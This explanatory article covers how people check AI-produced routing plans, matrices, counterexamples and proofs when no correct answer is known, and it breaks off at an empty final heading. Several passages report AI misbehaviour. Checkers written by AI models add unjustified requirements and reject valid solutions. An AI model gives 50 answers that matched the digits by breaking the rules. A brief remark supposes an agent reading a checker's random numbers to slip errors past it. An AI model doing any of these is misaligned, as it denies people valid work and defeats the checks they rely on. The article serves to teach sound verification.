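# Checking AI-produced plans and proofs when the right answer is unknown

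## What it means to check an answer nobody knows

The usual way to check an answer is to compare it with one already known to be correct, which computer scientists call the ground truth. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce schedules, routes, algorithms and mathematical proofs for problems that have no ground truth, and people often ask for these answers because nobody has one yet. Anyone who receives such an answer needs another reason to accept it.

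Suppose a delivery company asks an AI agent, a program that works through a task in many steps with little supervision, to plan tomorrow's routes. The company has one depot, vans with limited capacity, and several hundred customers, some of whom accept deliveries only between certain hours. The agent returns a list of stops for each van and a total cost. Nobody can look up whether a cheaper set of routes exists. Experts are often in the same position with their own test problems. *The XL Instances and the CVRPLib Best Known Solution Challenge* (Queiroga, Martinelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard collection of 100 routing problems with 100 to 1,000 customers each. After about a decade of work, researchers have proved the lowest cost for 61 of them. Most specialists believe that nearly all of the best routes on record for the other 39 are optimal too, because nobody has improved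 on any of them since June 2021, but this has not been proved.

The other case comes from mathematics. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic released an AI-produced proof of a conjecture called VP ≠ VNP, which the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). The conjecture concerns two numbers computed from a square table. For a table with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. In larger tables, too, the permanent's formula is the determinant's with every minus sign changed to a plus. A computer can find the determinant of a large table with a modest number of additions and multiplications. According to the conjecture, any method that computes the permanent with those two operations needs a number of them that outgrows every fixed power of the table's size. A reader of the proof has a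 long argument to check and no known answer to compare it with. The release also included a version in Lean, a formal language and program for writing mathematical statements and proofs that a computer can check.

### Three questions inside "is it right?"

A plan is a complete set of decisions, such as which van visits which customers, in what order, and when it leaves. A feasible plan follows all of the problem's rules, but it may not be a good plan. The objective is the number the planner wants to minimize or maximize, such as cost or profit. The optimum is the best value of the objective that any feasible plan can reach.

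*KAYROS*, a report on a routing program by Rascoussier, Billot and colleagues (2026), gives an example small enough to work by hand. One vehicle leaves the depot, visits customer 1, then customer 2, and returns. Customer 1 accepts service between hours 4 and 9, and customer 2 between hours 6 and 9. Each leg takes two hours, except that the first can take up to four in the morning rush. A driver who leaves at hour 0 reaches customer 1 at hour 2, waits two hours for service to start, and returns at hour 8, after eight hours away. A driver who leaves at hour 2 does not wait and also returns at hour 8, after six hours away. A driver who leaves later than hour 3 hits the rush and misses customer 2's closing time. Leaving at hour 0 or hour 2 is therefore feasible, and leaving at hour 3.5 is not. If the objective is to minimize the driver's time away from the depot, the optimum for this route is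 six hours.

In mathematics, the corresponding terms are statement and proof. A statement is a precise claim that is either true or false. A proof is a chain of steps that starts from accepted axioms and earlier theorems and ends with the statement, with each step following from what came before by a rule of logic. Mathematicians rarely write out every step. Klowden and Tao (2026) write in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* that mathematicians can agree on whether an argument holds because a doubter could in principle insist on the full detail. In practice, published arguments fall short of this ideal, and errors are common.

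Someone who asks whether an answer is right may be asking whether it obeys the rules, whether it is the best or correct one, or whether it solves the problem somebody actually had.

A program can check by arithmetic whether a delivery plan obeys the rules. It adds up the load in each van, tracks the time from stop to stop, and confirms that every customer gets exactly one visit. The website behind the 100 routing problems does this automatically for every submitted solution. The submitter learns little about quality from passing. When the site's organisers opened a 30-day contest on a new set of larger problems in January 2026, teams sent in 1,932 improvements to the best known solutions, and each one replaced a set of routes that was also feasible. Rascoussier and colleagues build sample routes into their test problems to guarantee that a feasible plan exists, and they likewise write that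 such a route "establishes existence, not quality".

If every step of a proof is logically valid, the conclusion follows from the axioms. A clumsy proof therefore establishes its theorem as firmly as an elegant one, whereas a delivery plan can be feasible but mediocre. However, a reader may find it hard to tell whether every step is valid. Klowden and Tao warn that AI-written mathematics can look flawless on the surface and still contain an error that invalidates it, such as the claim that all odd numbers are prime.

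An answer can obey every rule and be the best possible by the stated objective, and still solve the wrong problem. In the two-customer example, the driver gets back at hour 8 whether they leave at hour 0 or hour 2, so a company that told the agent to minimise the hour of return would rate the two plans equally. If the company pays drivers by the hour, leaving at 0 costs it two extra hours' wages, and no check against the stated objective would reveal this.

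AI-written code can also leave out a rule. In *Beyond Objective Equivalence*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) study AI models that turn a written description of a routing problem into code for an optimisation program. One rule the code must include is that every route passes through the depot. Without it, the program may serve customers 3, 4 and 5 with a closed loop from 3 to 4 to 5 and back to 3, which counts as visiting them although no van leaves the depot to drive it. On a particular test problem, the lowest-cost plan may not use such a loop. The faulty code then produces the same lowest cost as correct code, so comparing the two costs doesn't reveal the error. Luo and colleagues catch the omission by giving the code a plan that breaks only this rule and checking whether the code accepts it. Their method works because someone who knew the real rules wrote them down first.

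In mathematics, the same kind of error can occur in the statement of a theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solution in natural numbers when *n* is greater than 2. Klowden and Tao point out that the theorem is usually stated without specifying that the natural numbers start at 1. An AI system that starts them at 0 can "disprove" the theorem with 0³ + 1³ = 1³. A computer will correctly confirm the disproof because its logic is valid, but the statement it disproves is different from Fermat's.

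### Why finding and checking differ in difficulty

Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Nobody knows a method much faster than trying all groups of 300, and there are far too many to try. But checking a stranger's list of 300 names takes 44,850 look-ups, one for each pair, which a computer can do in an instant. Tens of thousands of practical problems share this pattern, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all. Whether such a method exists is the P versus NP question, which was still open in early December 2026.

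The easy check works only for claims that something exists. A list of 300 mutual friends proves that such a group exists, but evidence that there is no such group has to rule out every possible one.

Delivery routes combine the two kinds of claim. "This route costs 4,000 euros" is easy to check by adding up the legs, but "No route costs less" is a claim about all the other routes. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* describes the largest road-map example that anyone has solved. Checking the length of a proposed tour means adding 81,998 numbers from a table of walking times. Checking that no tour is shorter means accounting for all the possible tours, and their number is roughly a 2 followed by 367,308 zeroes.

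The team's own account, University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, reports that Keld Helsgaun of Roskilde University received the table on 10 December 2024 and found a tour of 15,399,990 seconds within an hour. By the next day he had one of 15,386,177 seconds, nearly four hours shorter, and by 14 December three independent runs of his program had reached that same length. By then the team was confident that the figure was very close to the optimum. Proving optimality took about three months and roughly 44 years of processor time, spread over many machines, and the final tour was no shorter than the one from the second day.

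The team proved that the tour was shortest without listing the others. They built an easier problem whose solutions include every real tour, along with many fractional mixtures of tours that no one could walk, and computed its smallest possible value. No real tour can be shorter than that value. They then added rules that all real tours satisfy and split the problem into cases, which raised this lower limit until it equalled the length of the tour they already had. A problem's general difficulty is also a poor guide to how hard a particular example is. Fortnow notes that even if no fast general method exists, existing programs may do well on the cases that people care about. The proof of the Korean tour covers only the table of estimated walking times, so a pedestrian who walks faster uphill than the software assumed might have a different shortest tour.

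An unsuccessful search for a counterexample is weaker evidence than it looks. Rascoussier and colleagues note, for their routing program, that failing to find a better valid route does not prove a route optimal, although finding one would refute the claim. Likewise, a general conjecture stays open after a million cases in which it holds, though a single counterexample can refute it by direct calculation. Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, a test of AI models on unsolved conjectures, remarks that the vast majority of open problems in mathematics ask for a proof of a general statement rather than an object that a program could test. One of them is VP ≠ VNP, the conjecture that there is no economical way of computing the permanent with additions and multiplications alone. Only an argument can rule out all such methods, including those nobody has thought of.

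### Checkers and the two ways they go wrong

A checker is any program, model or person that accepts or rejects a proposed answer. It makes a false acceptance when it accepts a wrong answer and a false rejection when it rejects a correct one.

Even ordinary grading software can accept wrong answers and reject valid ones. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes an audit of a program that grades scientific computations. The program accepted three of 800 outputs known to be wrong, a false-acceptance rate of 0.38%, and rejected six of 400 known to be valid, a false-rejection rate of 1.5%. In two of the false acceptances, a value in an electrical circuit was off by one unit, which the program missed because it tolerated small relative differences. In all six false rejections, the answer described a surface of the right shape but divided it into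 a different pattern of small tiles. Loosening the tolerance would have let through more errors like the circuit values, while tightening it would have rejected more valid answers whose numbers differed harmlessly.

False rejections can be a larger problem than false acceptances, but they attract less attention, perhaps because discarding a valid answer causes no visible accident. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests checkers written by AI models, and in all 36 of its set-ups they were less reliable at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. In the records analysed, most false rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution, often because the model had added a requirement that the task did not justify. A company using such a checker might discard a cheaper delivery plan and never find out.

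The auditors could compute their error rates because they knew which outputs were wrong. Nobody knows this for an open conjecture or a routing problem without a proven optimum. Anyone who applies an error rate from solved problems to unsolved ones assumes that the checker will do as well on the unsolved ones, where the mistakes may be subtler.

A low false-acceptance rate can also mislead by itself, because it describes only how often the checker accepts wrong answers. AI systems can produce thousands of attempts, and on hard problems most attempts fail. Even if the checker accepts only a small fraction of the wrong answers, they may outnumber the correct ones it accepts. The recipient wants to know the share of accepted answers that are correct, which *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) calls the checker's precision. The paper considers a system that keeps trying until the checker accepts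 an answer. In the long run, the chance that the accepted answer is correct settles at the precision, and more attempts do not raise it above that level. If the system cannot solve the problem at all, every accepted answer is wrong, however rarely the checker errs.

### The kinds of evidence

The plainest evidence about a plan or algorithm comes from testing it directly, by running the algorithm, adding up the costs or simulating the day's deliveries. A bound is a proven limit that no feasible plan can beat, such as the one proved for the Korean tour. A plan can be improved by at most the gap between it and its bound. Some answers come with a certificate, which is extra data that lets a simple program confirm that the answer is correct or optimal without repeating the search. When none of these shows how good a plan is, people compare it with the best solution available. This shows whether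 the plan is an improvement, but not how much better a plan could be.

A computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, but a person still has to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended theorem. A proof in ordinary prose needs a human or machine reader, and either can accept a wrong proof or reject a correct one. Re-derivation, or reaching the same conclusion by a separate route, can support a proof or a plan if the second route does not share the first one's mistakes.

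## Answers that can be tested directly

A computer can check some answers, such as a table of numbers or a set of formulas, by calculating whether they have the property that makes them right. The check doesn't require a stored solution or any knowledge of where the answer came from.

### A matrix of order 668

A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which every two rows are orthogonal, which for such rows means that they agree in exactly half of their positions. The rows + + and + − form a small example. Cook (2026), in *Constructing Hadamard matrices*, explains how the nineteenth-century mathematician James Joseph Sylvester made larger ones by arranging four copies of a smaller matrix in a square and reversing all the signs in the bottom right copy. Applied to the small example, this gives the rows + + + +, + − + −, + + − − and + − − +. Each of the six pairs of rows agrees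 in two places and differs in two.

The order of a Hadamard matrix is its number of rows. Apart from 1 and 2, only multiples of 4 are possible orders, and the Hadamard conjecture states that a matrix exists for every multiple of 4. From 2005 until August 2026, the smallest multiple of 4 without a known example was 668. On 12 August, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and two collaborators, assisted by the company's AI model Claude, announced matrices for all twelve missing orders below 2,000, including 668 (Liu 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*). They published a long string of signs and a short program that assembles it into the matrices, but did not explain how they had found the matrices.

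A matrix with 668 rows has 222,778 pairs of distinct rows. For each pair, a program multiplies the two rows entry by entry and confirms that the 668 products add up to zero. This takes about 149 million multiplications in all. Nechita (2026), in *New Hadamard matrices*, describes asking the coding agent Codex for about 20 lines of Python and running the check on a phone. Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues (2026), in *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices*, checked all twelve matrices and confirmed the claim.

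The check establishes that a Hadamard matrix of order 668 exists, even if the signs came from a lucky guess. Existence claims that rest on a theorem are less secure. Egan and colleagues point out that earlier publications wrongly listed orders 2,076 and 6,108 as settled, because two published results had omitted the condition that one of the ingredients must be symmetric. No one had a matrix of either order to multiply out, though researchers have since constructed both.

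A direct test can still go wrong if the program tests a weaker property than the intended one. Eliahou (2025), in *A 64-modular Hadamard matrix of order 668*, constructed a table of +1s and −1s in which the sum for every pair of rows is a multiple of 64. A Hadamard matrix requires each sum to be zero, but here a sum could also be 64, with the two rows agreeing in 366 places and differing in 302. A program that stores the sums in 8-bit numbers can have a similar flaw, because these numbers wrap around at 256 and a sum of 256 becomes zero.

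Nechita's one serious complaint about the announcement is that a large array of signs gives other mathematicians almost nothing to build on. Egan and colleagues recovered part of what was missing by studying the matrices. The matrix of order 668 has a border four entries wide around blocks built from four sequences of 166 signs, so 664 signs determine nearly all of it. Another researcher has since used the same arrangement to build matrices of orders 2,092, 2,292 and 2,588. The conjecture remains open. It covers infinitely many orders, and 95 multiples of 4 up to 10,000 still have no known matrix.

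### A counterexample in three dimensions

In July 2026, Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, posed in 1939, and credited the AI model Claude Fable with work leading to the counterexample.

The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map from three numbers to three numbers has nine rates of change, one for each output with respect to each input. Their determinant, called the Jacobian determinant, measures how the map stretches small volumes near a point. If it is not zero at a point, the map can be reversed near that point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the original one everywhere. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Terence Tao describes this as the assertion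 that local invertibility implies global invertibility.

*On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives Alpöge's map in full. With inputs *x*, *y* and *z*, the three outputs are:

*u* = (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*v* = *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

*w* = 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

A reader can check by hand that two different inputs produce the same output. If *x* = 0, *y* = 0 and *z* = −1/4, nearly every term is zero and the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). If *x* = 1, *y* = −3/2 and *z* = 13/2, then 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* are both −1/2. The first coordinate of the output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. No inverse exists, because (−1/4, 0, 0) could have come from either input.

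The other half of the check is to confirm that the determinant is constant. At the point (0, 0, −1/4), the three rows of rates are (0, 0, 1), (−3/4, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), which give a determinant of −2. This doesn't show that it is −2 everywhere, so a computer algebra program has to work out the nine rates as formulas, multiply out the determinant and confirm that every term containing *x*, *y* or *z* cancels. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* does both halves of the check in a few lines of code.

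Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* explains that maps with either property are easy to find, and the challenge was to find one with both. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also confirmed the result in Isabelle, a program for checking formal proofs. They extended it to every higher dimension by adding inputs that the map leaves unchanged. The two-dimensional case, which Liu says experts mostly care about, is still open.

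### Simulating a plan

A computer can also test a plan by carrying out its steps in a model of the world. VAL, a program that Richard Howey, Derek Long and Maria Fox described in 2004, does this for plans written in a standard planning language called PDDL. Its inputs are the possible actions, the starting situation, the goal and the proposed plan. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the action can happen, and effects, which change the situation.

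Suppose a van and a parcel are at a depot, and the goal is to get the parcel to a shop. Loading and unloading cost 1 euro each, and a drive in either direction costs 10. The plan is to load the parcel, drive to the shop and unload. The validator starts with the facts "van at depot" and "parcel at depot". Loading requires the van and the parcel to be in the same place. They are, so the validator deletes "parcel at depot" and adds "parcel in van". It then moves the van to the shop, confirms that the parcel is in the van before unloading it, and records "parcel at shop". After the last action, it finds the goal among the current facts and accepts the plan at a total cost of 12 euros.

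If the plan had the van drive off before loading, the validator would stop at the second action and report that the van and the parcel were in different places. Simulation shows whether a plan is feasible and what it costs, but not whether it is optimal. If the van loaded the parcel, drove to the shop, returned to the depot for no reason and drove to the shop again, the validator would still accept the plan, at a cost of 32 euros.

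VAL can also handle actions that take time and use up resources. If a drive requires fuel throughout, the validator checks that the tank is non-empty for the whole drive, not only at the start. Because this checking is mechanical, it scales to large tests of AI models. AIMS's *PlanBench*, a collection of published results from such a test, contains 11,076 items and the original judgements on whether plans were valid.

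The method becomes impractical when the plan is enormous. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, moving 64 discs from one peg to another takes at least 18 quintillion moves, each easy to check. More often, the description of the problem leaves something out. A validator can't detect that the shop closes at noon if the description has no closing times, and an AI agent that wrote both the description and the plan may have left them out of both. Fixed travel times cause a subtler problem, because a van due one minute before closing passes the test even though it would often be late on a real road. Repeating the simulation with many different travel times would expose this, provided the times resemble real traffic.

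### Checking a calculation with random numbers

Some answers are easy to define but slow to calculate. The usual way to multiply two square tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, combines every row of *A* with every column of *B*. For tables with 10,000 rows, this takes a trillion multiplications. If an AI-written program returns a table *C*, checking whether it equals *A* times *B* by repeating the calculation would take another trillion.

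In the 1970s the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a check that needs much less computation. The checker tosses a coin for each column and writes the results as a list *r* of zeros and ones. It then multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares that with *C* times *r*. Each of these three products combines a table with a single list, so for 10,000 rows one round takes about 300 million multiplications.

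Let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the program returns a matrix *C* with 51 instead of 50. With *r* = (0, 1), *B* times *r* is (6, 8), and multiplying by *A* gives (22, 50), but *C* times *r* is (22, 51), so the check catches the error. It also catches the error with *r* = (1, 1), where the results are (41, 93) and (41, 94). The wrong product passes with *r* = (1, 0), where both results are (19, 43), and with *r* = (0, 0), where both are zeros. The four choices of *r* are equally likely, so one round misses the error with probability 1/2.

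A wrong product passes each round with probability at most one half. If *C* is wrong, it differs from the true product in at least one entry, by some amount *d*. Suppose the coin for that entry's column is tossed last. It determines whether *d* counts towards the difference between the two sides in that row, so the two possible differences are *d* apart. At most one of them can be zero, and a nonzero difference exposes the error. A wrong product therefore passes 20 independent rounds with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576. A correct product always passes if the arithmetic is exact. With rounded decimals, the user has to allow small differences, which can let small errors through.

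This guarantee is stronger than an error rate measured on test problems because it applies to every wrong answer, including kinds nobody has seen before. The probability comes from the user's coin tosses, but the program has to commit to *C* before the user makes them. An AI agent that could read the random numbers in advance could return a table whose errors cancel for those lists. The chance that at least one wrong table passes also grows with the number of attempts. If a million wrong tables were each checked with 20 rounds, about one could pass. Another 20 rounds would reduce the chance for each table to less than one in a trillion.

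Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan described the general form of this idea in 1989 and called it a program checker. A program checker tests a program's answer for one particular input, and it may run the same program on other inputs to do so. It must accept with high probability if the program is correct on every input, and reject with high probability if the answer being tested is wrong.

One of their examples shows how a checker can handle a negative claim. A program is given two networks of dots and lines, and answers that no relabelling of the dots turns one into the other. This answer provides no object to inspect, so the checker secretly picks one of the networks by coin toss, shuffles its labels, and has the program compare the shuffled copy with the first network. If the two networks really are different, a correct program can always identify which one the checker picked. If they are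 the same network under different labels, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which one was picked, so the program gives the wrong response at least half the time, and repeating the test exposes the error.

### Relations between answers

Many programs have no checker of this kind. In 1982, Elaine Weyuker drew attention to programs whose correct output nobody can work out in practice. In 1998, Tsong Yueh Chen and colleagues introduced metamorphic testing, a way to test such programs without knowing the right answers in advance. The tester runs the program on one problem, changes the problem in a way that has a known effect on the right answer, and runs the program again.

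Adding a constraint to a delivery problem cannot lower the minimum cost, because every plan allowed under the new rules was also allowed under the old ones. Suppose a program meant to find the cheapest plan returns one costing 4,000 euros, and then, after the company forbids left turns, one costing 3,900. If simulation confirms that the second plan is feasible, the first was not the cheapest, and the company now has a plan that saves 100 euros. Likewise, doubling all costs must double the minimum. If the program returns a plan costing 8,100 euros after the original costs are doubled, that plan is not optimal, because the 4,000-euro plan would now cost 8,000.

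A violation proves that something is wrong, but passing proves much less. A program whose plans always cost exactly 10% more than the cheapest passes both tests, because both relations still hold. So does a program that ignores closing times in every run. Even a program that reports a cost of zero for everything passes, although checking that its plans are feasible and adding up their costs would reveal the error. A program that ignores the ban on left turns returns the same cost as before, which the relation allows.

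Better relations catch more errors. For example, a tester could add a constraint that forbids every plan costing 4,000 euros or less, and the reported minimum would then have to rise. But devising such relations requires knowing how the right answer must change, and errors that violate none of the tester's relations will still pass.

### Benchmarks made of open problems

Researchers can also test AI systems on unsolved problems when the answers can be checked directly. *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a set of 113 problems, 103 of them unsolved. Some require an object with stated properties, such as three mutually orthogonal 10-by-10 Latin squares, and a program checks the properties exhaustively. Others require an object that improves on the best published one. The largest group requires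 an exact formula for a number that computers can so far only approximate, and a program compares the formula's value with the known digits, usually to 20 places.

Agreement to 20 digits is strong evidence for a formula, but Wang and colleagues call such answers conjectures until someone proves them. A program that approximates the number by brute force can also match any number of digits without supplying a formula, so an AI model screens each answer for forbidden methods. GPT-5.6 Sol, working in Codex, solved ten of the 113 problems and gave 50 other answers that matched the digits but broke the rules. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the screening model may miss a loophole or reject an unusual but legitimate formula. Their tests produced six new results, and experts in the relevant fields verified all six.

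The research group Epoch AI runs a similar benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, with a custom checking program for each problem. According to its *About FrontierMath*, the group tests these programs on variants of the problems with known solutions, and a mathematician confirms each accepted answer before it enters the headline count. But according to the changelog on its *FrontierMath* page, the group removed two problems in July 2026 because their programs could not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. It later dropped a third because a counterexample, if there is one, might be too large for the program to check. The list also included the order-668 matrix, which the group marked as solved by AI on the day of the announcement. That label is provisional, because multiplying out the rows doesn't show who had the ideas.

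Both benchmarks have to leave out most open problems because, as Adamczewski objects, those problems call for a general proof rather than an object that can be checked. Some of the problems they include may have no solution. Epoch AI estimates that 10% to 40% of its own problems have no solution that its programs could accept. It also acknowledges that AI may turn out to be unusually good at this kind of problem, in which case success on the benchmark would be weak evidence of ability in the rest of mathematics.

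The objection holds for proofs, but we can't always sort open problems into the two kinds in advance, because whether a problem has a checkable answer can depend on whether the conjecture is true. The Jacobian conjecture was a general statement, but it was settled by a counterexample consisting of three short formulas.

Adamczewski's alternative, OEIS Open, avoids the restriction by accepting formal proofs. It contains 492 open conjectures about sequences of whole numbers, written in Lean, and an AI system may prove either the conjecture or its negation. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of them with a budget of $50 each. Most had probably received little attention from mathematicians, and one prolific author had proposed 37% of them. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses the same format for 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, chosen for their interest and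 difficulty. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four systems tested scored zero.

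## Proven bounds and the optimality gap

A proven lower bound on delivery cost limits how much cheaper another plan could be, and finding the bound doesn't require knowing the best plan. Simulating a delivery plan doesn't provide this limit.

Suppose a van can carry 10 units of weight, and we want to load it with as much value as possible from three items. Item A is worth 60 euros and weighs 6 units, item B is worth 40 and weighs 5, and item C is worth 35 and weighs 5. The van must take each item whole or leave it behind. An AI agent proposes loading A alone, for 60 euros. Adding either B or C to A would bring the weight to 11, but B and C fit together and are worth 75 euros, which is the optimum.

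Anyone can find this by listing the eight possible loads. With 100 items there would be more than a million trillion trillion loads, so the van's owner would need another way to judge the agent's proposal.

### Relaxing the problem

A relaxation is an easier version of a problem, made by dropping or loosening some of its rules. Every plan that satisfies the original rules also satisfies the looser ones, so the best relaxed plan is at least as good as the best real one. If the aim is to maximise value, the relaxed optimum is therefore an upper limit on the value of any real plan, and if the aim is to minimise cost, it is a lower limit on the cost.

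The most common kind is the linear relaxation, which allows fractions where the original problem requires whole numbers. In the example, the van may carry part of an item for the same part of its value. The best fractional load is easy to find by loading the items worth most per unit of weight first. A is worth 10 euros per unit, B is worth 8 and C is worth 7. The van takes all of A and fills the remaining 4 units with four-fifths of B, for a total of 60 + 32 = 92 euros. The van can't actually carry part of a sealed box, but the calculation proves that no real load is worth more than 92 euros.

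A skeptical owner can confirm this figure without trusting the program that calculated it. Suppose the van charges 8 euros per unit of weight. Carrying A costs 48 euros and leaves a profit of 12. Carrying B costs 40 and leaves nothing, and carrying C costs 40 and loses 5. So no selection of items can make a profit of more than 12 euros, even in a van with unlimited room. A load that fits weighs at most 10 units, so its charges are at most 80 euros. The value of a load is its profit plus its charges, so it is at most 12 + 80 = 92 euros.

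The same argument gives a valid bound for any price *p* that is not negative, though a badly chosen price gives a weaker one. The bound is 10*p* plus the total profit of the items still profitable at that price. A price of 7 gives 70 + 18 + 5 = 93, a price of 10 gives 100, and a price of zero gives 135, the value of all three items.

The dual problem is to find the price that gives the lowest bound. Weak duality is the fact that every price in that search gives a valid upper bound on the value of every feasible plan, including the fractional ones. The fractional load shows that the relaxed optimum is at least 92, and the price of 8 shows that it is at most 92, so it is exactly 92. In larger problems each rule has its own price, and if a linear relaxation has an optimum, some set of prices gives a bound exactly equal to it.

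### Three gaps and their order

The owner now has several numbers to compare with the agent's 60 euros. Suppose a weak solver (a general program for optimisation problems) had also found a load worth 60 euros. In what follows, *P* is the value or cost of the agent's plan, *R* is that of the reference plan, *O* is the optimum, *U* is an upper bound, and *L* is a lower bound.

| | When maximising | When minimising | A alone |
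|---|---|---|---|
| Reference gap | (*R* − *P*) / *R* | (*P* − *R*) / *R* | (60 − 60) / 60 = 0% |
| True gap | (*O* − *P*) / *O* | (*P* − *O*) / *O* | (75 − 60) / 75 = 20% |
| Proven gap | (*U* − *P*) / *U* | (*P* − *L*) / *L* | (92 − 60) / 92 = 34.8% |

When all the values are positive, the reference gap is at most the true gap, which is at most the proven gap. In a maximisation problem, *R* is at most *O* because the reference plan is feasible, and *O* is at most *U* because no feasible plan can exceed the bound. Each gap is 1 minus the ratio of *P* to the comparison value, so a larger comparison value gives a larger gap. In a minimisation problem, *L* is at most *O* and *O* is at most *R*. Each gap is then the ratio of *P* to the comparison value, minus 1, so a smaller comparison value gives a larger gap and the order of the gaps is the same.

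The order holds even if the plan beats the reference, which makes the reference gap negative. The order can fail if the values can be zero or negative, as profits can. In that case, it is safer to report the difference in euros.

Using both the reference gap and the proven gap, the owner knows that the true gap is between 0% and 34.8%. The reference gap alone, at 0%, could make the agent's plan look perfect. A better reference plan raises the bottom of the range. For example, if someone proposed loading B and C, the reference gap would rise to 20%, and the true gap would have to be between 20% and 34.8%. A better bound would lower the top of the range.

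A large proven gap does not show that a plan is bad. Loading B and C is optimal, but its proven gap against the bound of 92 is still 17/92, or 18.5%. The agent's plan is 32 euros below the bound. The optimal load would gain 15 of those euros, and the other 17 are out of reach for any load. Someone who doesn't know the optimum can't tell how the 32 euros divide.

### Tightening the bound with extra rules

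The bound is too high because the relaxation allows loads such as A plus most of B, even though A and B don't fit together. Extra rules can exclude these loads. Since A and C don't fit together either, every load of whole items obeys the rules "not both A and B" and "not both A and C". If *a*, *b* and *c* are the fractions of the three items on board, the rules become *a* + *b* ≤ 1 and *a* + *c* ≤ 1. The fractional load worth 92 breaks the first rule because its *a* and *b* add up to 1.8. Adding that rule alone lowers the bound to 88, the value of A plus four-fifths of C.

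With both rules, the bound falls to 75, and the proof takes three lines. Multiply the rule about A and B by 40, and the rule about A and C by 35:

40*a* + 40*b* ≤ 40

35*a* + 35*c* ≤ 35

Adding them gives 75*a* + 40*b* + 35*c* ≤ 75

A load is worth 60*a* + 40*b* + 35*c* euros. Because *a* cannot be negative, this is at most the left side of the last line, so no load is worth more than 75 euros. The multipliers 40 and 35 are prices on the new rules, just as 8 was a price on weight. The proven gap for B and C together is now zero, and the proven gap for A alone has fallen to 20%, which is its true gap.

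Solvers automatically look for such rules, called cuts. A cut must hold for every real plan, or the bound it produces may be false. If a faulty program also added "not both B and C", the relaxation's best load would be half of each item, worth 67.50 euros. The program would then report that no load is worth more than 67.50, although B and C fit in the van and are worth 75.

### Branch and bound

When cuts are not enough, a solver can use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases and relaxes each one separately. The best feasible plan must fall into one of the cases, so the highest of their bounds is an upper bound for the whole maximisation problem. The solver drops a case if it contains no feasible plan, or if its bound is no better than the value of the best plan already found.

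In the example, without the extra rules, the solver starts with the agent's load of A alone and a bound of 92. The relaxation included only four-fifths of B, so the solver considers loads with and without B separately. With B, there is room for five-sixths of A, which gives a value of 40 + 50 = 90. Without B, the best fractional load is A and four-fifths of C, worth 88. The overall bound is now 90.

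The solver next splits the loads that contain B by whether they also contain A. A does not fit with B, but without A the van can take both B and C, a real load worth 75. The loads without B could still be worth up to 88, so the solver splits these by whether they contain C. With C there is room for five-sixths of A, which gives a bound of 85, and without C only A is left, worth 60. The solver then splits the loads with C by whether they contain A. A and C do not fit together, and C alone is worth 35, so no remaining case can beat 75.

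| Step | Best load so far | Bound | Proven gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relax the whole problem | 60 | 92 | 34.8% |
| Split by B | 60 | 90 | 33.3% |
| With B, split by A | 75 | 88 | 14.8% |
| Without B, split by C | 75 | 85 | 11.8% |
| With C but not B, split by A | 75 | 75 | 0% |

The solver found the best load at the third step and spent the rest of the run lowering the bound. Large runs often follow the same pattern. Gurobi's *What is the MIPGap*, a help page from the maker of a widely used solver, describes runs that find the optimum while the gap is still, say, 40%, then spend the remaining time proving that no better solution exists. The Korean walking tour also followed this pattern.

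Each split can double the number of cases, so a solver may run out of time before it finishes. Its best plan and its bound are still valid when it stops. In *From Intents to Algorithms*, Ojaghi, Vilalta and Muñoz (2026) compare automatically designed rules for routing network traffic with the proven optimum where a solver can find it. For larger networks, they recommend using the solver's best plan with its bound and reporting those cases separately. Otherwise an average would mix true gaps with figures that may be too small or too large.

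When the solver does finish, its proven optimum lets us measure an AI model's true gap. *ConstraintBench* (Tso, Schmittou and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models, which newer ones have since overtaken, on 200 planning tasks without a solver. The best, GPT-5.2-pro, returned a feasible plan for 65% of the tasks, and those plans reached on average 95.2% of the proven optimum. Only 30.5% of all its answers were both feasible and within 0.1% of the optimum. In tasks about where to open warehouses and similar facilities, all of its plans were feasible, but none came within 0.1% of the optimum. The benchmark excludes every task for which Gurobi could not prove an optimum in time, so the results cover only problems that a solver can finish.

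### Why some bounds stay loose

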